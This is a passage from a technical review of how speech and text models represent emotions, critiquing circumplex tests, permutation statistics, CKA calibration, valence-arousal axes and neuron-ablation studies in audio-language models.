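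A straight gradient can appear curved when measured distances level off as true distances grow. Suppose that three emotions lie at 0, ½ and 1 on a loudness gradient, and that the measured distance is 1 − e^(−d), where d is the true distance. The two short distances measure .39 each, which adds up to .79 before rounding, but the long one measures only .63. The three emotions therefore can't be placed on a straight line and must form a triangle, with an angle of about 107° at the middle one. Adding more emotions along the gradient turns this bend into a smooth curve.

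Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out this curve for many evenly spaced points, with the same kind of levelling off. For a point at position x between 0 and 1, the coordinates are approximately proportional to

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

The first dimension rises along almost the whole gradient, while the second rises until the middle and then falls. This pattern appeared in a map of the 2005 voting records of 401 members of the US House of Representatives, which contained two horseshoes, one for each party. Psychologists call the pattern the Guttman effect, after Louis Guttman, who also introduced the term "circumplex".

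If the researcher drew both axes to the same length, six emotions spaced evenly along this curve would cover about 270° of a circle, and readers could easily mistake them for a circumplex with a gap. If the gradient is valence, readers could also mistake the second axis for arousal, because it separates very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions from neutral ones, and strong feelings tend to involve high arousal.

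The V-shaped map that Choi and Weber report, with neutral emotions at the point of the V, could have arisen because their distance measure has an upper limit. They measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a classifier told them apart. Accuracy can't exceed 1, and in one of their models it averaged above .9, so the larger distances had little room to grow. But they report that their main findings held with cosine distance, and some recent psychological work also describes a V shape in human ratings.

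The original distance table offers a simple way to distinguish a full circle from a gradient. The emotions at the two ends of the apparent arc should be close neighbours on a circle but the furthest apart of any pair on a gradient. The map is less reliable for this because bending the line brings its ends closer together.

### Tests of circular order and spacing

A circumplex makes predictions about distances that a researcher can count. If six emotions are 60° apart, six pairs are neighbours, six are 120° apart and three are opposites. Every neighbouring pair should be closer than every pair at 120° (36 predictions) and every opposite pair (18), and every pair at 120° should be closer than every opposite pair (another 18). A simple index of fit is

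(predictions met − predictions violated) / 72

The index is 1 for a perfect circular order. To judge significance, the researcher recalculates it for all 60 distinct circular orders of six emotions, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/60, or .017.

A low p-value here doesn't rule out a gradient. Six evenly spaced points on a straight line meet 57 of the predictions and violate 15, for a score of .58, and reordering the points tends to lower that score. All 15 violations involve pairs from opposite ends of the line, so the researcher needs to check which predictions failed as well as how many.

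Spacing requires a further test. One approach estimates an angle θ for each emotion from a model of their similarities:

s(i, j) = β₀ + β₁ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + β₂ cos 2(θᵢ − θⱼ) + …

The researcher then checks whether forcing the angles to be equally spaced makes the fit much worse. A rougher check is the variance of the gaps between neighbouring emotions on a map, which is zero when the spacing is even and large when the emotions bunch together. The emotions should also lie at similar distances from the centre.

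CREMA-D is poorly suited to any of these tests. Neutral has no place on the circle, and the other five emotions can be ordered around the circle in only 12 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is .083.

### What six classes can show

In brain studies, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* tests whether a correlation is positive across participants. M2D is a single network with no participants to sample, so the usual alternative is to shuffle the emotion labels. The strength of that test depends on how many different results the shuffling can produce.

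Kawamura and colleagues found that anger and happiness formed one group and the other four emotions formed another. In the loudness table above, the seven distances within these groups average 2.1 and the eight between them average 6.3, a difference of 4.1. Six emotions can be split into groups of two and four in 15 ways, and the other 14 all give a smaller difference. An exact permutation test therefore gives p = 1/15, or .067. Stronger data could not lower this value, because the observed grouping always counts as one of the 15.

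Dividing six emotions into two groups of three does worse. There are 20 ways to choose three emotions, but each division is counted twice, so there are only ten distinct groupings and the smallest possible p-value is .10. Such a test needs at least seven emotions to get a p-value below .05. Dividing seven into groups of two and five gives 21 groupings and a smallest p-value of .048, while groups of three and four give 35 and .029.

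These figures are valid only if the researcher chose the grouping in advance. Every distance table has some grouping that fits it best, so choosing that grouping afterwards and testing it on the same table is not a valid test. The 15 distances are also not independent observations, since each emotion contributes to five of them.

More detailed predictions make smaller p-values possible. If a theory gives each of the six emotions its own position, shuffling can produce up to 720 different results, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/720. This requires predicted positions for disgust and neutral, and the added detail lowers the p-value only if the finer predictions are right.

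Ratings of individual clips would let a researcher test whether M2D's representation follows arousal within a single emotion label. CREMA-D has 1,271 angry clips, for example, and listeners would presumably rate some as more aroused than others. If the clips were independent, a correlation of about .055 would be significant at the .05 level. But clips by the same actor resemble each other, and counting each of the 91 actors only once raises the threshold to about .21. The test could still detect much weaker correlations than a comparison of six averages could.

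The full set of 7,442 clips has about 27.7 million pairs, but this number greatly exaggerates the evidence because each clip belongs to 7,441 pairs. Adding clips also can't show that a pattern extends to emotions the dataset lacks. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) handles such generalisation by repeatedly resampling both the participants and the stimuli. Six emotions leave very little to resample, so a claim about emotions in general needs more categories.

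### Noise ceilings and chance levels

Listeners disagree, so even a perfect model of human hearing wouldn't correlate at 1 with every listener's distance table. A noise ceiling estimates the best score such a model could get. For the upper bound, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes finding the single table that best fits all the participants, since no model can score higher than that table. For the lower bound, the researcher finds the best table for all participants but one and tests it on the person left out.

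*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* applies the lower bound to brain responses to everyday sounds. It correlates each participant's table with the average of the other participants' tables and plots the result beside the audio networks' scores. Some researchers instead divide a model's score by the ceiling. A score of .20 under a ceiling of .25 and a score of .60 under a ceiling of .75 both become .80, although the data in the first case are much noisier. Bavaresco and colleagues divided their similarity scores by the ceiling but not their regression scores, because the division can make differences in data quality look like differences in effect size.

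If a model reaches the noise ceiling, researchers can't reject it based on the data, but they may not be able to reject its rivals either. Estimating the ceiling requires several people's ratings of the same clips. Labels taken from CREMA-D's script can't be used for this because they give each clip a single label that doesn't vary between people.

Fit scores have a lower limit set by chance as well as an upper limit set by noise, and for CKA the lower limit can be very high. For example, if two unrelated networks each produce six random centroids with 3,840 coordinates, the centroids within each network are almost equally far apart. The two arrangements therefore look alike, and CKA exceeds .99.

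Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show why the problem grows with a network's width. For two independent sets of standardised, uncorrelated coordinates, the expected squared size of the covariance between them is

d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of coordinates and n is the number of samples. Wider networks therefore look more alike unless the number of samples grows too. A correlation between distance tables doesn't have this upward bias, because it averages zero over all possible relabellings.

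Their remedy is to shuffle the correspondence between the samples many times, recalculate the score each time, and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

where s_max is the highest possible score. With a threshold of .60, for example, a CKA of .70 becomes .25, and anything below .60 becomes 0. In the example with six random centroids, the threshold would itself be close to 1, so the apparent match would disappear.

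Reporting only the best layer also inflates the score, because a researcher who tries all 12 of M2D's layers has 12 chances to get a high one. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to every layer and record the highest score, so their threshold accounts for picking the best layer.

Calibration can change a conclusion. Across 204 pairs of image and text models, the correlation between linear CKA and the text model's ability fell from .86 to .45 after calibration. For a measure of whether the models agreed on each item's nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about .85. The method assumes that any sample can swap places with any other, but CREMA-D clips are grouped by actor, so the researcher should shuffle only within each actor's recordings.

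### Comparing categories, dimensions and acoustics

A representation may match the arousal ratings only because both follow the sound. Multiple regression on distance tables can separate these influences to some extent:

D_model = β₀ + β₁D_categories + β₂D_valence + β₃D_arousal + β₄D_acoustic + error

A table's unique contribution is what it explains about the model's distances that the other tables don't. A common measure is the semi-partial correlation. For the arousal table, this means removing everything the other tables predict and correlating the remainder with the model's distances. With only 15 distances and four correlated predictors, almost no independent variation would be left to estimate each contribution, so this approach needs distances between individual clips.

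The best model for such a study comes from brain research. In *The representational dynamics of perceived voice emotions evolve from categories to dimensions*, Giordano, Whiting and colleagues (2021) played 78 emotional cries to ten people. The cries were blends of emotional and neutral voices, which Whiting and colleagues also used, and blends of two emotions.

Each participant spent eight sessions in brain scanners, four with a method that locates activity precisely and four with one that times it precisely. They then judged how different the two sounds were in each of the 741 pairs from each speaker, without being told to attend to emotion. They rated each sound's valence, arousal and intensity of anger, disgust, fear and pleasure only in the last session, so the questions about emotion could not influence the earlier judgements.

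From these ratings the researchers built three distance tables per participant. The distance between two sounds in valence or arousal was the difference between their ratings. For categories, it combined the differences in all four intensities:

D_categories(i, j) = √Σ (cᵢₖ − cⱼₖ)²

where cᵢₖ is the intensity of emotion k in sound i. A fourth table measured acoustic differences with a bank of filters that approximates early processing in the auditory system. The three emotion tables overlapped even after the researchers removed acoustics. Categories correlated at .37 with valence and .15 with arousal, and valence correlated at .33 with arousal.

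The values below are each emotion table's unique correlation with the participants' judgements of difference and with their brain responses. They are Fisher z values, which are close to ordinary correlations when they are this small.

| Distance table | Judged difference, acoustics removed | Brain responses, with time after the sound began |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | .373 | At least .051 at 157 and 177 ms; .049 at 397 ms |
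| Arousal | .089 | .078 at 237 ms; .043 at 557 ms; .228 at 717 ms |
| Valence | .046 (not significant) | .080 at 757 ms |

Categories explained the judgements much better than valence and arousal together. In part of the right temporal lobe, categories explained more of the brain activity than the two dimensions at 157 milliseconds, but the dimensions explained more at 717 milliseconds in almost the same place. Giordano and colleagues conclude that the brain forms categories first and dimensions later. *Automatic Brain Categorization of Discrete Auditory Emotion Expressions* likewise reports brain responses to vocal emotion categories that are at least partly independent of acoustics.

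The comparison may have favoured categories. The category table was built from four ratings and each of the others from one, although the researchers subtracted the advantage this would give by chance. The sounds were also blends of four emotion categories. Blending changed the category ratings no more strongly than the valence and arousal ratings, which counts against a simple bias, but the choice of emotions still matters. Only one of the four was pleasant, and Whiting and colleagues found that stronger versions of it didn't sound more pleasant. Sadness and contentment were not included. A set of sounds that covered the full range of valence and arousal would have tested these two dimensions more fairly.

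The acoustic control is the hardest part to carry over to an audio model. Giordano and colleagues measured acoustic differences in 100 time windows but removed only those in the first window from the judgements, because removing all 100 would have overfitted the data. Acoustic differences later in the cries could therefore have remained in the emotion tables. For the brain data, they could use timing to address this problem, because the acoustic information that best distinguished categories arrived about 300 milliseconds into the sound, too late to explain a response at 157 milliseconds.

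M2D receives the whole clip at once, so timing can't provide the same safeguard. A version of the study for M2D could use the network's 12 layers in place of moments in time, but it would need a fuller table of acoustic features, including loudness, pitch and timbre throughout the clip. It would also need clips that listeners had rated for valence, arousal and several emotion categories, with enough pleasant and calm clips to test every part of the valence-arousal circle fairly.

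## Whether trained representations arrange emotions in a circle

Belaref and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find Russell's circle in a speech model. They repeated two of Russell's word experiments with neural networks in place of students. The speech model was wav2vec 2.0, and the main text model was RoBERTa, which is trained to fill in missing words. Some of the networks had only self-supervised training, and others were then trained further on emotion labels. They conclude that the circle is present in the networks' representations "rather than being solely an artifact of human labeling".

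### Scoring every circular order

In one of Russell's experiments, students arranged eight words in a circle: aroused, excited, pleased, contented, sleepy, depressed, miserable and distressed. Belaref and colleagues reduced each clip's representation to ten principal components and computed a centroid for each word. They then scored every possible circular order. If "aroused" always comes first, the other seven words can follow in 7! = 5,040 orders. The smoothness score of an order is the sum of the cosine similarities between neighbours:

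S = cos(p₁, p₂) + cos(p₂, p₃) + … + cos(p₇, p₈) + cos(p₈, p₁)

Here p₁ to p₈ are the centroids in the order under test. If the eight emotions were evenly spaced around a circle, the correct order would score 8 × .71, or 5.66. Swapping two neighbours would replace two of the .71s with zeros and lower the score to 4.24.

Any set of centroids has a smoothest order, even if they form a line, two clumps or a random scatter, so finding one doesn't show that the centroids form a circle. Belaref and colleagues report which order was smoothest each time, but not its score or how much smoother it was than the others.

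The score doesn't require even spacing either. If the centroids matched Russell's eight positions but with the valence axis shrunk to a tenth of its length, six of the eight emotions would lie within 6° of straight up or straight down from the centre. Russell's order would still rank first, with a score of 4.38.

Some of Russell's students swapped neighbouring words, so Belaref and colleagues accept four orders as matches: Russell's own, its reverse, one with "pleased" and "contented" swapped, and one with "depressed" and "miserable" swapped. An order and its reverse have the same score and count as one, so three of the 2,520 distinct orders are matches. If all 2,520 were equally likely, a match would occur by chance 0.12% of the time.

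| Data | Model | Emotion training | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences containing the eight words | BERT (text) | No | Russell's, with "depressed" and "miserable" swapped |
| TESS | wav2vec 2.0 | No | None given, because the clusters were inseparable |
| TESS | wav2vec 2.0 | Yes | Fear, anger, happiness, pleasant surprise, disgust, neutral, sadness |
| MSP-Podcast, speech | wav2vec 2.0 | Yes | Russell's |
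| MSP-Podcast, transcripts | RoBERTa | Yes | Russell's, but with "contented" between "aroused" and "excited" |
| MSP-Podcast, both | Fusion of the two | Yes | Russell's |

### The order on TESS

Belaref and colleagues describe the generic wav2vec 2.0 model's representation of TESS as a mixed, random space. This is their only reported result for a speech model without emotion training. It doesn't support a circular arrangement, but it isn't strong evidence against one, because they looked at the final layers. De Oliveira and colleagues found that HuBERT's layers up to the fourth were the most useful for predicting arousal, so a clearer arrangement might exist in earlier layers.

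The emotion-tuned model separated the seven TESS categories. Belaref and colleagues read the winning order as a fall in arousal from fear to sadness, as if the circle had been flattened onto one axis. The order roughly fits that reading, but surprise comes late in it, even though Russell's sorting data place "astonished" even higher on the circle than "afraid".

The same order also fits the circle fairly well. Leaving out disgust and neutral, which Russell's data don't cover, it differs from his order only in that happiness and surprise are swapped. The smoothness score joins the two ends of any sequence, so it is poor at distinguishing a gradient from a circle. The distance between fear and sadness, the two ends of this order, would be more informative, but Belaref and colleagues do not report it.

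### Where the order on MSP-Podcast comes from

The perfect matches are the main evidence for the circle in speech, and they depend on how the researchers grouped the clips. The MSP-Podcast subset labels clips only as happy, angry, sad or neutral, not as "contented" or "sleepy", so Belaref and colleagues grouped them by listeners' ratings of valence and arousal. They drew eight discs of equal size on the valence-arousal plane, one around each of Russell's positions. They gave each clip whose ratings fell inside a disc that disc's name and discarded the rest. The "sleepy" centroid, for example, averages clips that listeners rated low in arousal and about neutral in valence, whether or not the speakers sounded sleepy.

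The groups therefore formed a circle before the network received any sound. The 0.12% figure assumes that the network's representation is unrelated to the ratings, which is implausible for a network tuned on emotion labels. If the representation varies smoothly with both ratings, even if valence affects it only a tenth as strongly as arousal, neighbouring discs will have similar centroids and Russell's order will tend to fit best.

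A network could pass this test without representing valence or arousal. For example, its representation might record only each clip's category label and keep the four categories equally far apart. Suppose the clips in the "excited" disc are all happy, those in "distressed" all angry, those in "depressed" all sad and those in "contented" all neutral. Each disc in between holds an even mix of the labels on either side, so "aroused" is half happy and half angry. After subtracting the average, neighbouring centroids have a similarity of .58, and no other pair has a similarity above zero. Russell's order therefore gets the highest score, 4.62. The circle in this example comes entirely from how listeners' ratings relate to their labels.

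Real discs won't be so neatly mixed, and the text result shows that the grouping doesn't guarantee a match. The tuned RoBERTa model used the same ratings but put "contented" next to "aroused", a mistake one would expect if transcripts reveal little about arousal, as Lahtinen and colleagues found in Finnish. The speech model's success therefore shows that its representation is related to the ratings or to the labels that go with them, which is expected after emotion training.

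Belaref and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They took the fusion model's representations from before its classification head, the final stage that turns a representation into a category, and argue that the structure therefore can't be an artefact of the boundaries between categories. This rules out the possibility that they merely plotted the model's answers. But training adjusts the earlier layers so that the head can tell the categories apart, so the categories still shape the layer just before it. The imaginary network above has no classification head, and its circle still comes from human labels.

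A better argument for their position is that category labels don't specify which categories are similar. If an emotion-tuned network places "angry" closer to "sad" than to "neutral", that similarity must come from the clips or from the network's earlier training. To use this argument, a researcher would need to compare the centroids of the original categories, as Belaref and colleagues did on TESS, instead of groups formed from ratings. Four categories would be too few for a strong test.

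Two further runs on the same MSP-Podcast clips would help. The first would use an untuned wav2vec 2.0 model, preferably with several layers. If it reproduced Russell's order, emotion training could not be the explanation, although the grouping would still depend on ratings. The second would replace the network with a few measurements of loudness and pitch. If those also gave Russell's order, the result would not show that the network represents anything more than the sound. Belaref and colleagues don't report either run, but they do say that a generic model matched the tuned ones only on the sentences that contained the emotion words.

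They also conclude that disambiguating everyday emotional expression requires combining speech and text. Their ordering results don't support this, because the speech model alone had no words out of place.

### Sorting words without emotion training

Belaref and colleagues got better evidence by adapting Russell's other experiment, in which students sorted 28 words into the eight categories. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model, wrote 50 phrases for each word, such as "I feel happy about the outcome", and a generic RoBERTa model turned each phrase into a vector. The researchers averaged the vectors of five phrases for each category, then assigned each word's phrases to the category with the most similar average. They used Russell's formula to convert each word's category counts into an angle.

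The paper reports that 21 of the 28 words landed within 30° of Russell's positions, well above the roughly five expected from random angles. Its figures are inconsistent, however. It gives 23 words within 60°, which leaves five beyond that, but it names only one, "annoyed", at 70.1°. It also lists six words as moderate matches. With the 21 good matches, that makes 27 within 60°, which is probably the correct total.

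Some of the results fit the circle less well. Phrases for "aroused" went to the excitement category 37 times and to the arousal category once. Across all 28 words, only about two dozen of the 1,400 phrases went to arousal, so the top of the circle was nearly empty. The angles could still be roughly right because excitement and distress lie on either side of arousal. Belaref and colleagues state that confusions occurred between adjacent categories, not opposite ones, but their table has 12 of the 50 "calm" phrases under distress, which is opposite contentment. The counts for "calm" in their text differ from those in the table.

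This experiment supports the claim that a model can learn much of the circle without emotion labels. But the model learned from text, and Russell's circle describes the meanings of words. We would expect a model trained to predict words to place "glad" near "pleased". The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained only on sound would place a glad voice near a pleased one.

### A valence axis from nine emotion names

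In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) looked only for valence, not the whole circle. The method starts with nine category names: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration, tenderness and neutral. For text models, Radwan prepared about 50 short passages per category, roughly 60% drafted with a language model, and computed the centroid of each category's representations. The proposed valence axis is the first principal component of the nine centroids. Projecting a new input onto this axis gives its valence score.

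The audio version uses CLAP, an encoder trained to match sounds with written descriptions. Instead of the passages, Radwan used about 50 clips per category from ESC-50, the collection of everyday sounds that Kawamura and colleagues also used. The main result is a mean AUC of .906 on ESC-50. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so .5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

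That figure can't be correct as described. Radwan presents it as the average of 50 tests, each of which separates one class of sounds from all the others. A single score puts the classes in one order, and classes near the middle of that order can't stand out from the rest. For 50 classes of equal size, the highest possible average is

½ + 25 / (2 × 49) = .755

even if the researcher decides separately for each class whether high or low scores count as a match. The .906 must come from some other calculation. A more believable figure comes from a test that separated positive sounds from negative ones, where the AUC was .751.

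The sounds used to build the axis may also overlap with those used to test it. Nine categories with 50 clips each would use 450 of ESC-50's 2,000 clips, and the test also used ESC-50. Radwan mentions a "held-out class" in a checklist at the end of the paper but doesn't explain which classes were held out or when. If the axis depends on laughter as an example of amusement, other clips of laughter would be expected to score as positive. A convincing test would use sounds from a different collection, or at least from classes not used to build the axis.

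Radwan calls the axis "label-free" because nobody marked the passages or clips as positive or negative, but "few labels" would be a fairer description. The axis depends on human categories, since someone had to decide which sounds belonged under tenderness and which under disgust. Those categories contain a good deal of information about valence. Four of the nine are unpleasant and four are pleasant, so valence is a likely candidate for the largest difference among them. For the text models, Radwan also chose the layer by testing the axis on sentences labelled positive or negative.

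CLAP had already learned from language. *The Circumplex Degeneracy Behind the Rare-Class Limit in Affect Recognition* (2026) suggests how much that could matter. Its experiments on images of faces added a training penalty based on distances between emotions in valence and arousal. The penalty changed the pattern of errors for a self-supervised face encoder but not for an encoder trained on images and text, whose features already contained the circumplex structure. CLAP's valence axis may likewise come more from the written descriptions than from the sounds.

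Radwan also reports that a simple classifier fitted to valence scores in one medium works in the others. Classifiers fitted to text, images and brain recordings all had an AUC of .764 on sounds. The results are identical because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and a classifier with one slope and one constant can only keep or reverse that order. Any such classifier whose slope has the right sign would get .764, so this isn't evidence that the media share an axis.

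The method failed on electrical recordings from the brains of 123 people watching emotional videos, with an AUC of .512. On the first component, joy was at .71, fear at .69, neutral at .02 and sadness at −.21. Radwan describes this direction as arousal-like and replaced it with one fitted to positive and negative labels. The failure shows that the method finds the largest difference between the chosen categories, which need not be valence. That difference tends to be valence in text, but in speech it could easily be arousal, as the order on TESS suggests.

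### Valence and arousal in text models

The evidence from text models is stronger, and it is usually clearer for valence than for arousal. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words, and the researchers averaged its activations to get one vector per emotion. For 45 emotions with human ratings, the first principal component correlated at .81 with valence and the second at .66 with arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check and expect that even a simple model of word meanings might give a similar result. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested that expectation on Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training. Before any layer had processed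 the tokens in context, their vectors gave correlations of .48 for valence and .18 for arousal. Two-thirds of the way through the network, the correlations were .72 and .67, but the arousal result held only with all 171 emotions and in late layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found arousal weaker than valence in all six Gemma 2 models it examined.

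Fitting the axes to ratings produces higher correlations, but they are weaker evidence. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used regression to find the directions that best predicted a model's own valence and arousal ratings for 27 emotion labels. In Llama 3.1-8B, the correlations were .97 for valence and .87 for arousal. They caution that the regression aligns the axes with those ratings by construction, though this doesn't strictly guarantee a circular arrangement. But with correlations this high, a plot of the emotion vectors has to resemble a plot of the ratings, so much of the circle could come from the ratings. When Sun and colleagues applied the axes to 44,728 words that people had rated, the correlation was .71 for valence and only .23 for arousal.

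Choi and Weber used Procrustes alignment, a stricter test. Their V-shaped maps agreed significantly with human ratings of emotion words in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 layers of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. About two, two and four layers would agree by chance, although neighbouring layers are too similar to count as independent tests. The arrangement is real but is a small part of the geometry. In Gemma-2-9B, by one measure, the variance was spread across about 17 dimensions, and 20 emotions can span at most 19. The emotions were therefore almost equally far apart, with a slight tendency to follow valence and arousal.

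These results come from models trained on text, so they can't replace evidence from speech. Valence is easier to detect than arousal in text, but arousal is easier to detect in the voice. A text model could therefore have a strong valence axis and a weak arousal axis, while a speech model could have the reverse.

### What training on emotion labels adds

Emotion training mainly makes the categories easier to separate. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Scenes*, measured this with Whisper's encoder and IEMOCAP clips labelled angry, happy, neutral or sad. They compared low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a network's weights fixed and trains small extra matrices alongside them, with freezing the whole encoder and training only an output stage. Average recall across the four categories was .582 with the frozen encoder and .774 with LoRA in one large version of Whisper, and .433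 and .767 in a later version. Guessing would give .25, so the frozen encoders contained some information about emotion, although the tests in *EmoNet-Voice* suggested otherwise. LoRA training made far more of that information usable.

Most of the change happened in the later layers. Ma and colleagues passed each layer's output through the trained output stage to see what the model would answer from that layer. With LoRA, the early and middle layers were far from the final answer, and agreement with it rose sharply from about layer 27. A researcher who looks for emotion neurons or a circle in the last layers of a tuned encoder is therefore looking where the labels have had the most influence.

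Anger and happiness were the hardest categories to separate. In plots of 100 clips, neutral speech formed a stable cluster even with the smallest extra matrices, while anger and happiness were badly confused at that size and separated clearly only with matrices eight times as large. A simple explanation is that angry and happy voices sound alike, which may also be why the two emotions share neurons in M2D even without emotion training. Ma and colleagues instead suggest that positive emotions have subtler acoustic expressions, but this doesn't explain the difficulty with anger. The plots are weak evidence because they show so few clips, but they suggest that the similarity exists before training on emotion labels and that this training counteracts it.

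Training on emotion labels may make a circle less likely. Standard training on categories penalises mistaking anger for fear as much as mistaking it for joy, so the best solution is to put all the categories equally far apart. Yamauchi and Aizawa measured how well the distances between emotions in three text models correlated with distances on a circumplex, before and after training on category labels. In mE5, the correlation fell from .574 to .317, while the quality of the emotion clusters rose from .342 to .760. The correlation also fell in Qwen3-Embedding-4B, from .522 to .305, but rose in Llama-3.2-3B, from .217 to .358. When Yamauchi and Aizawa instead specified the circular distances in the training objective, the correlation exceeded .7 in all three models.

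Nobody seems to have made the same before-and-after measurement on speech, but an older study comes close. In *Learning Arousal-Valence Representation from Categorical Emotion Labels of Speech*, Zhou, Zhang and Duan (2023) tried to get valence and arousal from a model trained only on emotion categories. They fine-tuned WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, on emotion labels and then placed each clip on a valence-arousal plane. Each clip started near a position that psychologists had published for its category, such as valence .81 and arousal .51 for happy, or valence −.51 and arousal .59 for angry. A program then moved the clips so that those with similar representations were close together.

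On nine IEMOCAP categories, the positions agreed fairly well with listeners' ratings, with concordance correlations of .566 for valence and .672 for arousal. A model of the same design trained directly on the ratings scored .317 for valence and .718 for arousal. When Zhou and colleagues left out the published positions, agreement fell close to zero. The tuned representation could group the clips, but the groups' positions on the plane came from the published psychology research.

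The tuned model may still have arranged the emotions in a circle. The agreement score compares predicted valence with rated valence and predicted arousal with rated arousal, so a perfect circle rotated by 90° could also score zero. Procrustes alignment would have corrected for any rotation and shown whether the emotions were in the wrong order or only rotated.

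## Emotion-sensitive neurons and what interventions on them show

A model's representations can separate emotions clearly without showing which neurons the model relies on to name an emotion. Zhao and colleagues looked for these neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They recorded which neurons fired for each emotion, chose a small set for each, and then switched those neurons off or amplified them to see how the models' answers changed.

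### Choosing the neurons

The models answered multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained a speech clip, five numbered emotion words in random order, and an instruction to reply with a number only. Zhao and colleagues first ran the unmodified models and kept only the clips that the models labelled correctly, because wrong answers would add noise. As a result, the model chose "anger" on every clip kept for anger, so a neuron that prepares the answer will look just as selective as one that responds to the voice.

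The recordings come from the language-model half of each system. Every layer there computes two vectors, u and v, and passes u through a smooth function:

g = u / (1 + e^(−u))

The layer then multiplies g and v entry by entry, so each entry of g scales the matching entry of v. A neuron in this study is one entry of g. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* that Qwen2.5-Omni has 28 layers with 18,944 of these neurons each, or 530,432 in all.

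A language model processes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of sound or text. For each neuron and each emotion e, the firing rate is

P(e) = K(e) / T(e)

where T(e) is the number of token positions in the examples of that emotion and K(e) is the number at which the neuron's activation is above zero. Zhao and colleagues compared four rules for turning these rates into a score:

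- The frequency rule uses P(e) itself.
- The entropy rule is the one that Kawamura and colleagues adapted for M2D. A low score means a selective neuron.
- The mean-difference rule uses |P(e) − P̄|, where P̄ is the neuron's average rate over all the emotions.
- The margin rule takes the emotion with the highest rate and subtracts the second-highest rate. The neuron scores zero for every other emotion.

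Suppose that one neuron has the firing rates in the first row below. Its average rate is .22.

| | Anger | Joy | Surprise | Neutral | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | .42 | .30 | .20 | .10 | .08 |
| Mean-difference score | .20 | .08 | .02 | .12 | .14 |
| Margin score | .12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The margin rule gives this neuron .42 − .30 = .12 for anger and nothing for joy, although the neuron fires fairly often for joy. The mean-difference rule ranks sadness second because it ignores the direction of the difference, so its "sadness neurons" can include neurons that rarely fire for sadness.

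The entropy of these rates is 1.44, or 90% of the maximum for five emotions, which makes the neuron look unselective. Because the entropy rule ignores how often a neuron fires overall, it would rank this neuron below one that fires at 1% of the positions for anger and 0.1% for each other emotion. The margin rule would give that second neuron a score of only 0.009.

For each rule and emotion, Zhao and colleagues kept the top 0.5% of neurons, about 2,650 in Qwen2.5-Omni.

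### Switching the neurons off and turning them up

Deactivation multiplies the chosen neurons' activations by zero, and steering multiplies them by 1 + α, where α is positive. Neither changes the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues tested each set of neurons on clips they had not used to choose it, with the same number of clips for each emotion. The matched effect is the change in accuracy on the emotion they chose the neurons for, and the unmatched effect is the average change on the other four. The gap is the matched effect minus the unmatched effect. A large negative gap under deactivation means the damage is specific to the matched emotion.

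The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast.

| Model | Rule | Deactivation, matched | Deactivation, unmatched | Gap | Steering, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Frequency | −7.62 | −7.33 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| | Entropy | 1.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| | Mean difference | −13.09 | 0.19 | −13.28 | 2.48 |
| | Margin | −13.50 | 1.75 | −15.25 | 2.73 |
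| Kimi-Audio | Frequency | 0.27 | −0.55 | 0.83 | −0.99 |
| | Entropy | −0.81 | −0.92 | 0.10 | −0.38 |
| | Mean difference | −13.63 | −1.27 | −12.36 | 2.25 |
| | Margin | −11.65 | 0.44 | −12.09 | 1.94 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Frequency | −34.62 | −35.30 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| | Entropy | −6.49 | −1.88 | −4.61 | 1.06 |
| | Mean difference | −15.17 | −1.96 | −13.21 | 2.97 |
| | Margin | −14.63 | 0.70 | −15.33 | 3.35 |

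The margin and mean-difference rules gave gaps of about 12 to 15 points in all three models. Deactivating random sets of the same size changed accuracy by about half a point at most, so the effect depends on which neurons are deactivated. The frequency rule shows why the unmatched effect must also be measured. In Audio Flamingo 3, deactivating the neurons it selected lowered accuracy by about 35 points for every emotion, to roughly the 20% expected from guessing. Those neurons are essential to the model but not specific to any emotion.

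A small set of neurons can thus change how often a model gets one emotion right. It is less clear that the neurons help the model to recognise that emotion. Because the test sets are balanced, the effect of one set on overall accuracy is

(matched + 4 × unmatched) / 5

For the margin rule in Qwen2.5-Omni, the average change across the five emotions is (−13.50 + 7.00) / 5, a loss of only 1.3 points. The model did much worse on the matched emotion but slightly better on the other four. If the matched emotion were anger, the model could have lost its ability to recognise it. But the same pattern would appear if the model had only become less likely to answer "anger" for any clip, because it would then miss angry clips and stop mislabelling others as angry. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare the probability that the model gives to "anger" on angry clips and on others.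 If angry clips still ranked higher as reliably as before, only the model's overall tendency to answer "anger" would have changed.

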